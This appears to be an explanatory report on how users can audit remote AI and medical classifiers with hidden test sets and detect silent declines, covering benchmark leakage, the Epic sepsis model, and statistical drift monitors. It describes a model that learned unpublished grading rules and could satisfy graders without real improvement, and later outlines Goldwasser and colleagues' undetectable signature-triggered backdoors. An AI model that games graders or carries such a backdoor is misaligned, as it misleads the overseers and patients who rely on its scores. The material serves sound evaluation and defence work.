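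Truong and colleagues use the SAT, the American university entrance exam, as their main example. The College Board, which runs it, keeps the live questions confidential and has supervisors watch the candidates. It also publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well SAT scores predict university grades, including for different demographic groups. A university can therefore decide how much weight to give a score without seeing the questions. Truong and colleagues see a similar combination in the face recognition tests run by the US standards agency NIST.

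Testing a remote model calls for stricter secrecy than the SAT does. An SAT candidate partly remembers a few questions afterward, but an auditor has to send the operator the full text of every question each time it runs the test.

The marking rules need protection as well as the questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a task that asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. The instructions give no vocal ranges, but the marking program checks for four particular ones. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its list included all four ranges. An automatic judge also found such unpublished rules stated in the model's ordinary attempts at nine of 63 tasks, compared with one for its predecessor. A model that has learned the rules can satisfy the marking program without improving the work in any way a user would notice.

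Truong and colleagues are inconsistent about scoring, which they define as part of the content but later include among the things to publish. A sensible compromise would be to publish the measure and hide the details that would help raise a model's score. The clinic could say that its score is the share of scans labelled correctly, that the scans come from its adult patients, and that later examinations confirmed every diagnosis. It would withhold the scans and their labels. The operator could still tune the classifier for scans of adults, but the clinic would welcome that if it treats mostly adults.

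Some recent tests follow this pattern. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests language models on Australian clinical policy, has a published method, 30 public questions and 112 hidden ones. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law, has a public part, a hidden part that determines the ranking, and a reserve of 672 questions to replace the hidden part if it leaks. For the 13 models in the original study, the public and hidden scores differed by at most 0.16 points, so a new model that does much better on the public part has probably been exposed to those questions. CAISI's PortBench followed the pattern less closely in May 2026, when the agency had published scores but not yet a detailed description of the test.

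### Economic models of deliberate secrecy

Truong and colleagues support their case with economic models in which one party sets the terms of a reward and another decides how to earn it. Here the auditor sets the test and the operator responds.

Braverman and Garg model people who can alter their features, at a cost, to get a better result from a classifier. They show that the classifier that maximises accuracy minus these costs must contain some randomness. A hidden test whose questions change from one run to the next is random in this sense, because the operator can't predict exactly which preparation will help.

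Ederer, Holden and Meyer study what happens when an evaluator hides how much weight it gives to different measures. Suppose an auditor scores the clinic's classifier both on catching disease and on clearing healthy patients. If the auditor announces that catching disease counts for 80% of the score, the operator may put nearly all its effort there. The auditor could instead announce that it will choose at random between that weighting and its reverse. An operator that dislikes risk will then work on both measures to avoid doing badly under either weighting. Ederer and colleagues show that this can beat every transparent scheme, provided the operator dislikes risk and knows better than the evaluator which measure it finds easier to improve. If the operator doesn't mind risk, the random choice may achieve no more than a fixed 50–50 weighting. A large company may not care much about the risk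 of one bad result at one clinic, though it might care about a widely read rating.

Bernheim and Whinston found that when nobody can verify some aspects of performance, it is often best for a contract to leave some of the verifiable ones unspecified too. For instance, an auditor might promise to grade an operator's safety without fixing the threshold for an A. This differs from hiding a fixed threshold, which the operator can try to guess.

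Secrecy also has drawbacks in this literature. Ghalme and colleagues show that a hidden classifier can be less accurate than a public one, especially when its owner doesn't know what people believe about it. The operator of the clinic's classifier might wrongly guess that the test contains mostly children's scans and tune for those, making the classifier less accurate for adults. In work by Bechavod and colleagues, people pool what they learn about a hidden rule, and those in better-informed groups gain an advantage. Several operators could similarly compare their scores to infer what a fixed hidden test contains.

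The value of secrecy also depends on whether the operator responds to the test by gaming it or by making real improvements. These models therefore support hiding weights and thresholds only under certain conditions. The case for hiding the questions is simpler and needs no assumption about the operator's attitude to risk. A machine-learning model can memorise questions it has seen, and an operator can recognise them.

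### Objections to hiding the questions

A user who monitors one service needs to know its accuracy and how that has changed, but public tests have been more reliable for ranking models than for measuring their accuracy. The Max Planck essay points out that statisticians prescribed locking test sets away, but researchers put them on the internet and made rapid progress anyway. ImageNet, a public test of image recognition, guided the field for nearly a decade. Its ranking of models largely held on other datasets, but absolute accuracies did not carry over in the same way. The essay adds that even rankings are less reliable for language models, because nobody outside the developer knows how much each one has been trained for the test.

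A more serious objection is that outsiders can't correct questions they can't see. *SWE-ABS* (2026) examined SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 programming tasks with automatic checks, and strengthened the checks on 251 of them. The stronger checks rejected 2,184 of 11,041 proposed solutions, lowered the scores of the top five systems by an average of 14.56 points, and changed the rank of every system in the top 30. If SWE-bench Verified had been private, these weaknesses might have gone unnoticed.

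The keeper of a private test can do some of this work itself. Zhang and colleagues had a second group solve every new problem without seeing the intended answer, and discarded the 689 of 2,108 problems on which the two answers disagreed. But a keeper's own reviewers may miss the same faults it does, and they have less reason to look for embarrassing ones than a rival researcher does.

Secrecy also prevents others from repeating the test. If the design is published, a second auditor can follow it to write new questions and see whether the results agree. For example, Zhang and colleagues wrote GSM1k to follow the pattern of GSM8K so closely that readers could hardly tell the two apart. Writing new questions is more expensive than downloading a file of them, and when two auditors disagree, neither can inspect the other's set to find out why.

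Publishing every question and continually adding new ones to stay ahead of contamination, as some advocates of openness propose, is less suited to monitoring because a score on this month's questions is hard to compare with a baseline from different ones. It may work for comparing models on the day of their release. Publication is also irreversible. *M-GATE* (2026), a language test with a private question set and a public leaderboard, notes that researchers can sometimes detect contamination afterwards but can't undo it. A keeper can still publish a hidden test later, as Zhang and colleagues promised to do with GSM1k by June 2025, or sooner if three unrelated open models reached 95% on it.

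Finally, anyone relying on a private test's results must trust whoever keeps the test. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, object that the keeper alone controls access, updates and scoring. They propose that keepers publish retired questions and commit to current ones in advance by publishing a *hash*, a short code computed from a file. Anyone who later receives the file can recompute the code, which would differ if the file had been altered even slightly. If the clinic published a hash of its scans and diagnoses in January, it could later prove to an inspector that it had not swapped in harder scans before June. The hash would not prove that the diagnoses were right, or that the clinic had reported the classifier's answers honestly.

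## How users can build and maintain a hidden test set

The clinic does most of the work on a hidden test before it sends any scans to the service. It has to choose the scans and find out what each one shows, and a mistake at this stage affects every later score.

### Choosing the cases

The clinic should use a random number generator to pick the 400 scans from a complete list of its scans from some period. A doctor who picked them by hand would probably include too many memorable cases. Using only scans that already have a confirmed diagnosis would also skew the sample, because doctors mostly order biopsies for patients whose scans look suspicious. Healthy patients who never came back would be missing, so the test would poorly measure how often the classifier raises false alarms. The clinic should therefore draw the scans first, look for the answers afterwards, and record how many scans it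 found no answer for. Scans from before the clinic began using the service are safest, since the operator may keep copies of the scans it receives.

A random sample contains few examples of anything rare. If 1% of the clinic's scans show a fast-growing tumour, 400 random scans will include about four, too few to measure how well the classifier finds such tumours. The clinic can instead draw its 400 scans from the other 99% and add 100 scans of fast-growing tumours as a separate group. Suppose the classifier labels 368 of the 400 correctly (92%) but only 60 of the 100 (60%). Pooling the groups would understate its overall accuracy, at 85.6%, because fast-growing tumours appear in a fifth of the test scans but only 1% of the clinic's scans. Weighting each group by its real share gives 0.99 × 92% + 0.01 × 60%, or 91.7%.

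That average would fall by only 0.2 points if the number of tumours the classifier correctly found dropped from 60 to 40, so the clinic should also track the tumour group's score separately. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recommends dividing public datasets on safety-critical systems in a similar way and estimating how severe the harm could be in each scenario.

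### Finding the right answers

*Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, the Royal College of Radiologists' (2026) guidance for British hospital departments, recommends checking AI tools against pathology results or the patient's final outcome where possible. Otherwise, a department can use the radiologist's report or follow-up imaging. Pathology results and final outcomes are more reliable but take longer to arrive. A cancer that everyone missed may be found only a year after the scan, so the clinic's newest scans will have its least certain diagnoses.

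Whoever supplies the answers should not see the classifier's output first. In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025) studied a commercial detector of bleeding in the brain on 29,766 head scans from fourteen hospitals, using the radiologists' reports as the answer key. The radiologists could see the detector's result when they wrote those reports, so if one of them wrongly accepted a mistake by the detector, it would count as a correct answer.

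Experts also disagree with each other. Suppose two doctors mark the clinic's 400 scans independently, each finds disease in 40, and they agree on 380 scans, or 95%. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, since two people who each labelled 10% of the scans "disease" at random would agree on 82% of them (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.95 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Of the 50 scans that at least one doctor marked as diseased, both marked only 30.

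The 20 disputed scans account for five points of the score. A third doctor can settle them, and the clinic can report the score with and without them. Discarding them would make the test easier than the clinic's real work, since scans that doctors disagree on are probably hard for the classifier too. Sometimes the records don't contain an answer. Two radiologists on Flanders's team read 1,726 of the reports by hand and found 236, about 14%, too ambiguous or incomplete to establish whether there was bleeding. They had mainly picked reports that seemed to contradict the detector, so the share among ordinary reports is probably lower.

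### Epic's sepsis model

An answer key can also be misleading if it defines the condition badly. Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, supplied a model that predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs. Hundreds of US hospitals used it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a check of the model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays.

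A common measure for such a model is the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher risk score than one who doesn't. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, but the researchers measured 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays and still missed 67% of sepsis cases (1,709). It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not given antibiotics in time.

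Most of the gap seems to come from the answer keys. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that key by flagging patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the official one and excluded risk scores calculated after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, accepted Epic's analysis on its own terms but thought its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients. To find out whether the model would help its doctors, a hospital would have needed its own test.

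The hospital could not have relied on another hospital's test either. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, external tests of the model found AUCs ranging from 0.47 (slightly worse than random guessing) to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. The hospitals had kept the first version running silently, and it scored from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. The update therefore improved accuracy, but results still varied by site. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set its alert threshold at 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set it at 37. A hospital that copied Emory's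 threshold might miss far more cases than it expected.

Wong and colleagues also calculated the AUCs without patients who developed sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count, because the second version can't give a reliable score that early without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. As of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

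### Storing and running the test

The clinic should freeze the finished scans and answers as version 1, together with the rule for marking an output right or wrong. It should also save every output the classifier gives, as well as the total score. If a doctor later finds a wrong diagnosis in the answer key, the clinic can then create version 2 and re-mark the January outputs with it. Without re-marking, the score could rise or fall just because the key changed.

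The clinic should store the answers on a computer that the operator can't access, which may take some care if the operator also hosts the clinic's image archive. A file name such as "tumour_017", or a diagnosis in the data attached to an image, would reveal the answer. The clinic should also remove patients' names, unless this would make the test scans look different from ordinary ones.

The clinic should run the scans through the same software, account, settings and image processing that its staff use. Otherwise it may test a different service from the one its patients depend on, as a tester of Claude's API would have done in spring 2026. The clinic should also record the software version at each run. In Britain, regulations in force since October 2024 already require hospitals to keep an inventory of software that helps to interpret X-rays and similar images, including its current version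 and the year they installed it. If the score falls between two runs, a new version number would suggest a cause, although an unannounced change may not alter the number.

The classifier may fail to return an answer for some scans. Flanders and colleagues did not record how many scans the bleed detector failed to process, so their figures cover only the scans it completed. The clinic should count failures separately, because if the classifier began rejecting difficult scans, its accuracy on the rest could rise.

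### Replacing old questions

Patients and scanners change, so after a few years the 400 scans may no longer resemble the scans the clinic now handles. The clinic can then build a new set and test the classifier on both sets for a few months to link the new scores to the old baseline. If the classifier scores 90% on the old set and 87% on the new one, the clinic can continue the old series by adding three points to later scores on the new set. A later score of 84% would correspond to 87% on the old scale, but the unadjusted 84% is still the better estimate of the classifier's accuracy on current patients.

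This adjustment assumes that the gap between the two sets stays the same when the service changes, which is less likely the more the sets differ. The clinic could instead replace 100 scans at a time and compare consecutive runs on the 300 scans they share.

The clinic needs to explain a large gap before adjusting for it. With 400 scans in each set, a three-point gap could easily be chance, but a ten-point gap could not. Either the newer patients are harder to diagnose or the old scans have leaked to the operator. To find out which, the clinic can test the classifier on fresh scans from the same months as the old set. If it does much worse on these than on the old set, the old set has probably leaked.

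Between replacements, the clinic can reweight the scans it has. If children make up 10% of the test set but 30% of current patients, each child's scan should count three times as much as before and each adult's about 0.78 times as much. *Not Your Grandfather's Test Set* (Taskazan, Navratil and colleagues, 2020) automates this by grouping similar cases and comparing each group's share of the test set with its share of current use. Reweighting can't help with kinds of patients that the test set doesn't include.

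### What hospitals do now

Many hospitals adopt prediction tools without testing them on their own patients, according to Wong and colleagues. The American College of Radiology (2026) has approved its first practice guideline for imaging AI, under which practices should test each tool locally before use, monitor its performance afterwards and decide in advance when they would stop using it. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists advises departments to track how often doctors and the AI disagree, and to watch especially closely after a software update or the arrival of a new scanner.

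The American College of Radiology also runs Assess-AI, a registry that compares the outputs of hospitals' AI tools with answers that language models extract from radiologists' reports. A hospital can compare its results with national figures for the same use and investigate individual disagreements itself. According to Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*, four health systems were fully connected to the registry and dozens more were joining.

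These programmes mostly track a tool's results on each month's new patients. This shows how the tool performs under current conditions, but a fall in measured accuracy could come from the patients, the scanner, the radiologists' reports or the tool itself. Re-running the tool on a frozen set of scans rules out the first three causes. Routine monitoring can also make the tool look more accurate than it is if doctors have learned to defer to it, because they will disagree with it less often. A hospital that can run both kinds of check would learn more than it would from either alone, and it can use cases from the routine checks in the next version of the hidden test.

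### Saving on marking

Expert answers are the expensive part of any such check, and one way to save money is to ask for them only when something looks wrong. In *MLDEMON*, Ginart, Zhang and Zou (2021) propose a more cautious version for a stream of live cases. Their program measures how unusual the latest inputs, or the model's confidence scores, are compared with earlier ones. It asks an expert to mark cases more often when they look unusual, but never less often than a fixed minimum rate. It estimates accuracy as the share of correct outputs among the most recently marked cases. For example, a clinic might have a doctor check one scan in 50 normally and one in ten after it buys a new scanner.

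The minimum is essential because swapping the model doesn't make the inputs look unusual. Ginart and colleagues compared their method with marking at fixed intervals and with marking only after an alarm, using eight data streams, including spam emails, weather records and masked faces. Their method had the best trade-off between marking effort and error in 19 of 24 comparisons. Marking only after alarms sometimes did worse than marking at fixed intervals, and they proved that it can fail completely in the worst case. The guarantee for their method assumes that accuracy drifts gradually, but an operator can replace a model overnight. The clinic would also need to correct for the extra unusual cases before using the marked scans as a representative test set.

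Taskazan and colleagues estimate accuracy on unmarked cases. They sort marked cases by the model's confidence and record how often the model was right at each level. They then assign each new case the accuracy recorded for its confidence level and average the results. In experiments on clothing pictures, bank marketing and credit card defaults, their methods cut the number of new labels needed for a given accuracy by 80% to 100%. The estimate depends on the link between confidence and accuracy staying the same. If an update raised the model's confidence but lowered its accuracy, as happened with Microsoft's speech recogniser, the service would look better when it had become worse. The method is therefore better suited to changes in the clinic's patients than to silent changes by the operator.

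A language model can also do the marking. Flanders and colleagues had nine of them read the radiologists' reports and decide whether each described a bleed. The models made systematic mistakes, such as counting scalp swelling as bleeding inside the skull. The detector's score also depended on the marker. On a correlation scale where 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.52 with GPT-4o alone and 0.57 with a majority vote of all nine. A clinic that switched markers between January and June might mistake the difference for a change in the detector. The operator of a remote marker can change it silently too, so it is safer to run a fixed model on the clinic's own computer, as Flanders's team did with eight of the nine.

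A small number of human marks can correct the bias in a large number of machine marks, a technique called *prediction-powered estimation*. Suppose a language model reads the follow-up reports for 2,000 scans and marks 88% of the classifier's answers right. A doctor and the language model then both mark another 200 scans, chosen at random. The language model marks 10 wrong answers as right and two right answers as wrong. It therefore overcounts right answers by eight in 200, or four percentage points, so the corrected accuracy is 84%.

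The typical random error of this estimate is about 1.9 points, compared with 2.6 for the doctor's 200 marks alone. The doctor would have to mark about 390 scans to do equally well without the language model. The doctor can mark fewer scans because the two markers rarely disagree, and this benefit would shrink if the language model made more mistakes. The doctor has to mark a new sample for each run, because a change in the classifier may change which mistakes the language model makes.

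glide's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for a statistics package, simulates the method for a chatbot that makes things up in 28% of conversations. The machine marker is biased and puts the rate ten points too high. Each simulated week it marks 100 conversations, and people mark 20 of the same ones. After 50 weeks the corrected average was 29.9%, close to the truth. The method was slow to notice a change, though. In a second simulation the true rate began to climb after week 15, but the alarm came only in week 38, when the rate had nearly doubled. The delay arose partly because the monitor averages over all the weeks so far.

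### What an average score leaves out

A test of 400 cases is too small to rule out rare failures. Suppose the clinic worries about one grave kind of error, such as overlooking a very large tumour, and sees none in its 400 random scans. If the true rate of such errors is *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)⁴⁰⁰. That chance is still 5% when *p* is about 0.75%, so the clinic can't confidently exclude a rate that high. If it takes 20,000 scans a year, that rate would mean 150 grave errors a year. To exclude a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence, it would need about 3,000 scans without a failure. The separate group of tumour scans helps because it tests more of the patients for whom this error is possible, but the clinic can only build such groups for kinds of error it has thought of.

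Someone may also plant a failure in a model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on its own held-out applications and finds it as accurate as the company promised. But the company has built in a secret way to get any loan approved by changing a few details of the application, such as the last digits of the amount. The company could sell this method to applicants.

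Their construction uses digital signatures, codes that prove who sent an electronic message and that only someone with a secret key can produce. The altered model checks whether the fine details of an input contain a valid signature. If they do, it gives the answer the signer wants, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the two models differ, so a larger hidden test would not help the bank. They also showed that, for some training methods, even a full inspection of the model would not reveal the flaw.

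The proof shows that such flaws are possible, but not that any company has planted one. The operator of a remote service wouldn't need this construction, since it can change individual answers at any time. One defence is to add random noise to each input, which can destroy the hidden signal. This works only if the user knows roughly how large that signal could be, and enough noise to destroy a strong signal might also make the model useless for ordinary cases.

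## Telling a real decline from chance

Scores on even a well-built test vary somewhat from one set of cases to the next. Before complaining to the operator about a lower score, the clinic needs to know how large a drop could be due to chance.

### The noise in a score

Suppose a language model solves 56% of programming tasks in the long run, and a tester tries it on 50 of them. Each task counts as 1 with probability *p* = 0.56 and as 0 otherwise. A success lies 1 − *p* above the long-run average and a failure lies *p* below it. The average squared distance, called the variance, is therefore *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging over *n* independent tasks divides the variance by *n*. The square root of the result is the *standard error*, the typical distance between a score and the long-run accuracy:

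standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For 50 tasks, the standard error is 7 points. About 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the long-run accuracy, so an unchanged model could score anywhere from 42% to 70%. The clinic's 400 scans give a standard error of only 1.4 points at 92% accuracy, because there are more of them and because *p*(1 − *p*) is small when *p* is close to 1. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

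A comparison is noisier than a single score because both scores contain random error. If the clinic had used 400 different scans in June, the two variances would add, and the difference between 92% and 85% would have a standard error of 2.2 points. The fall of seven points is about three times that, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about once in 500 comparisons. Researchers usually call a difference *statistically significant* if it is more than 1.96 standard errors, which an unchanged service would produce less than 5% of the time.

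### How large a test has to be

A test must also be large enough to find the falls that matter. Its *power* is the probability that it detects a real fall of a given size. If accuracy really fell by 1.96 standard errors, luck would push the measured fall below the threshold half the time, so the power would be only 50%. For 80% power, the usual target, the real fall has to be 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach the threshold and another 0.84 as a margin for bad luck. If accuracy goes from *p*₁ to *p*₂, the number of runs needed in each period is

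*n* = 2.8² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

A tester needs about 2,400 independent runs before the change and another 2,400 after it to detect a fall in accuracy from 58% to 54%. Detecting a fall from 58% to 56% would take about 9,600 runs in each period. The same calculation gives a test's *minimum detectable change*, the smallest fall it would usually detect. For a clinic that starts at 92% accuracy and uses two separate sets of 400 scans, that is about six percentage points.

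### Using the same questions twice

These figures assume that each period has its own questions. If the questions differ and the samples are small, the comparison can be worthless. In April 2026 BridgeMind, which runs a test of how often models make things up, announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% and called this proof that Anthropic had weakened it. The claim spread widely, but the researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the earlier score came from six tasks and the later one from 30 (VentureBeat, *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude*, 2026). On the six tasks in both runs, the score had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%. Calcraft thought the bigger swing came mostly from a single result for invented answers, which BridgeMind had not repeated.

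Using the same questions both times removes the variation that comes from drawing different ones. Suppose the clinic runs its original 400 scans again in June, and the classifier gets 34 scans wrong that it used to get right and 6 right that it used to get wrong. The other 360 results are unchanged, so they don't affect the difference. If the update had made the service neither better nor worse for patients in general, each of the 40 changed scans would have been equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 34 to 6 would occur less than once in 100,000 times. The standard error of the difference is √40/400, or 1.6 points, compared with 2.2 for separate sets. By this method, known as McNemar's test, a fall from 368 correct scans to 365 would be much weaker evidence of a decline. If five scans had got worse and two better, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance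 45% of the time.

A language model's answers vary from one run to the next, so each question has its own probability of success. Only questions with a probability between 0 and 1 add noise to the score. If a model always solves 20 of the 50 programming tasks, never solves 14, and solves each of the remaining 16 half the time, it averages 56%, and the standard error of a day's score is 4 points. The standard error would be 7 points if every task had a 56% chance of success. Repeating the test daily for 30 days would reduce the standard error of the average to about 0.7 points, provided the daily results are independent.

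The 34 tasks with certain outcomes don't help the tester find a small decline, either. Suppose the model gets slightly worse and solves each of the 16 borderline tasks 37.5% of the time instead of 50%. The score on all 50 tasks falls by 4 points, which equals its standard error. The score on the 16 borderline tasks alone falls by 12.5 points, which also equals its standard error. The tester learns exactly as much from the 16 tasks as from all 50, and could run the 16 three times a day instead of all 50 once.

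Testing only on borderline questions saves work, but the score is a poor estimate of the accuracy users get. A fall of 12.5 points on these questions may mean a much smaller fall in ordinary use. The test could also miss a serious fault that shows up mainly on questions the model had always got right. The clinic needs to know how many of its patients' scans the classifier gets right, so it should keep the easy scans in its test set.

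### Looking every day

Each daily check of a score brings a new chance of a false alarm. GLIDE's *Monitors*, a guide to the statistics package used in the chatbot simulation, explains that if each check has probability α of raising a false alarm, then *t* independent checks raise at least one with probability 1 − (1 − α)*ᵗ*. With α at 5%, thirty daily checks have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm. Someone who tests an unchanged service daily for a month and reports the worst day will therefore usually report a false alarm.

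The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of checks. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in a month below 5% means allowing each daily check a chance of about 0.17%. With 50 programming tasks and an accurately known baseline, accuracy must then fall by 22 percentage points to trigger an alarm, instead of 14. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, a workshop paper, found the same trade-off in five common methods for detecting changes in a model's inputs. The correction reduced false alarms but often made the methods miss real changes.

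In *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, a programmer named Brown set a baseline of 65% on coding tests for Claude Code with Opus 4.7. Brown then reported a score of 52% and called the fall a real drift because it was significant at the 5% level. Over 95 daily checks, an unchanged service would be expected to cross that threshold four or five times by chance. Brown describes about a week of lower scores, which would be better evidence than one bad day, but gives a figure for only one day. Brown also sells access to many competing models, and the article recommends being able to switch between them.

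### The Page-Hinkley rule

Tests designed for continuous watching add up evidence over many days. AI Stupid Level is a website that repeatedly tests 25 language models on coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. It uses a method called the Page-Hinkley test, which it describes in AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring* (2026). Let *x*ₜ be the median score on day *t*, and *m*ₜ the average of all the daily scores up to that day. The test keeps a running total *S* of how far each score falls below the average, minus a small tolerance δ:

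*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + (*m*ₜ − *x*ₜ − δ), with *S*₀ = 0

The test statistic is the difference between *S*ₜ and the lowest value *S* has reached so far. An alarm goes off when this difference exceeds a threshold λ. While the service is stable, random high and low scores mostly cancel out and the tolerance makes *S* drift downwards, so the statistic stays near zero. A lasting decline pushes *S* up day after day.

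For coding and reasoning, AI Stupid Level sets δ at 0.01 and λ at 0.30, presumably for scores from 0 to 1, and requires ten days of scores before an alarm. The example below applies this rule to a model that scores exactly 0.80 for ten days and then falls to 0.70.

| Day | Score | Average so far | Added to total | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.800 | −0.010 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.70 | 0.791 | +0.081 | 0.081 |
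| 12 | 0.70 | 0.783 | +0.073 | 0.154 |
| 13 | 0.70 | 0.777 | +0.067 | 0.221 |
| 14 | 0.70 | 0.771 | +0.061 | 0.283 |
| 15 | 0.70 | 0.767 | +0.057 | 0.339 |

The alarm comes on day 15, the fifth day of lower scores. After a single bad day, the statistic would have risen to only 0.081 and then fallen once the scores recovered.

The amounts added shrink each day because the low scores pull down the average they are compared with, so the test can miss a small decline entirely. If the model's score had fallen from 0.80 to 0.77 after ten stable days and stayed there, the statistic would have peaked at about 0.12 and never set off the alarm, however long the decline lasted. After 100 stable days, the average would move more slowly, and the same fall would set off the alarm on the eighteenth day of the decline. AI Stupid Level restarts the calculation whenever it changes a set of tests, so its histories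 are sometimes short.

The site chose its tolerance and threshold by trying values on its own past scores until ordinary fluctuations no longer caused alarms. Nobody outside the operators knows for certain which of those fluctuations reflected real changes in accuracy, so settings chosen this way may miss small declines. For tool use, where λ is 0.50, the statistic must also stay above the threshold for three daily runs in a row to trigger an alarm.

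The site also has a faster check for sudden failures. Every hour it sends each model two fixed questions, twice each, and compares the results from the last 6 and 24 hours with those from the week before. It uses Welch's *t*-test, a standard way to compare two averages when one period may be more variable than the other. The check raises an alarm only if the score falls by at least 12 points and chance would produce such a fall less than 1% of the time. When the site inserted 22 artificial falls from 100 to 50 into its records, the check found them all, with a median delay of four hours. Falls that large are easy to detect, so this result is little evidence of how well the check would handle a fall of 15 points.

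On 8 November 2026, all 75 of the site's Page-Hinkley detectors, three for each model, had enough history to work, and none had raised an alarm. That is good evidence against a recent collapse in any of the 25 models, but much weaker evidence against a loss of two or three points. The coding score comes from only seven tasks in each round. Running each task seven times reduces the effect of random variation in the model's answers, but it can't detect a decline in work that the seven tasks don't cover.

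### Limits that hold at every look

Another approach guarantees that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, no matter how often someone checks. An ordinary 95% confidence interval contains the true value in 95% of cases at a single planned check. A 95% *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one per check, with a 95% chance that every interval contains the true value at the time of its check.

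GLIDE explains the mathematics in terms of betting. Suppose the clinic can tolerate an error rate of 8% and checks one new, randomly chosen scan at a time. A gambler who thinks the rate has risen to 15% starts with £1 and bets everything on each scan. The gambler's money is multiplied by 15/8 when the classifier is wrong and by 85/92 when it is right. If the true error rate is 8%, the average factor is 0.08 × 15/8 + 0.92 × 85/92, which is exactly 1, so the game is fair. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, the gambler's chance of *ever* holding £20 is then at most 1 in 20. The clinic can therefore check the gambler's money after every scan and raise the alarm when it reaches £20, with at most a 5% risk of ever raising a false alarm.

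If the error rate has risen to 15%, the gambler typically reaches £20 after about 110 scans, provided the decline began when the betting did. If the decline began 200 scans later, the gambler would typically be down to about a penny by then and would need nearly 280 more scans to reach £20.

GLIDE's version splits the money among bets of many sizes, since nobody knows beforehand how far accuracy will fall. It takes cases in batches, calculates a lower limit on the average error rate so far, and raises an alarm when that limit passes a threshold set by the user. It too reacts slowly after a long stable period, so the guide suggests averaging over only the most recent batches. The clinic could also start a new bet every quarter, but it would take on a new 5% risk each time.

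### Marginlab's alarm of January 2026

The best-known public alarm about a language model's accuracy came from a tracker run by the company Marginlab, which created it in response to the three serving faults that Anthropic had described in September 2025. Every day Marginlab ran 50 programming tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro through Claude Code, the same program customers use, which was then running Opus 4.5. In late January 2026 the tracker showed that the success rate had fallen over the past month from a baseline of 58% to about 54%, and marked the fall as statistically significant.

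The result set off a long argument on the forum Hacker News. Ofir Press, a co-author of the original SWE-bench, objected that 50 tasks run once a day were too few and that much of the change in the scores could be noise. Press would have run 300 tasks five or ten times a day, which is 1,500 to 3,000 daily runs, or 30 to 60 times Marginlab's 50. With 3,000 runs a day, a tester could detect a four-point fall from one day to the next.

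Press also said that overloaded servers at Anthropic could cause some of the variation. Others replied that a tracker should capture this, since it affects customers too. That is reasonable if the tracker separates wrong answers from rejected requests.

Another commenter found a mistake in the statistics. Marginlab seemed to calculate the uncertainty of only one of the two scores and treat the other as exact. The graph began on 8 January, so the 54% score probably came from about 1,100 runs, which would give it a margin of error of 2.9 points. The four-point fall is significant if the 58% baseline is exact, but if the baseline came from a similar number of runs, the margin for the difference is 4.1 points and the fall is not quite significant. Several commenters asked where the baseline had come from, and one wondered whether the graph had started on an unusually good day.

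Marginlab also modelled each task as a coin toss with the same odds, although it seems to have used the same 50 tasks each day. If Claude Code always solved some of them and never solved others, the score was less noisy than Marginlab assumed, and a difference of four points could be well beyond what chance would produce. But a slow server or a new version of Claude Code can affect all 50 tasks on the same day, which makes daily scores vary more than independent tosses would. The monthly fall therefore suggested a real decline, but Marginlab's calculation did not establish one. The tracker also tested for changes over a day, a week and a month, which gave it three chances of a false alarm every day.

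Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, then wrote in the discussion that Anthropic had found a fault in Claude Code, in the software around the model. The fault dated from 26 January, and Anthropic had rolled it back on 28 January. Asked whether Anthropic had its own tests for such declines, he said it did, but that this software was hard to evaluate because people use it for so many different tasks. Anthropic had since added tests to catch this fault.

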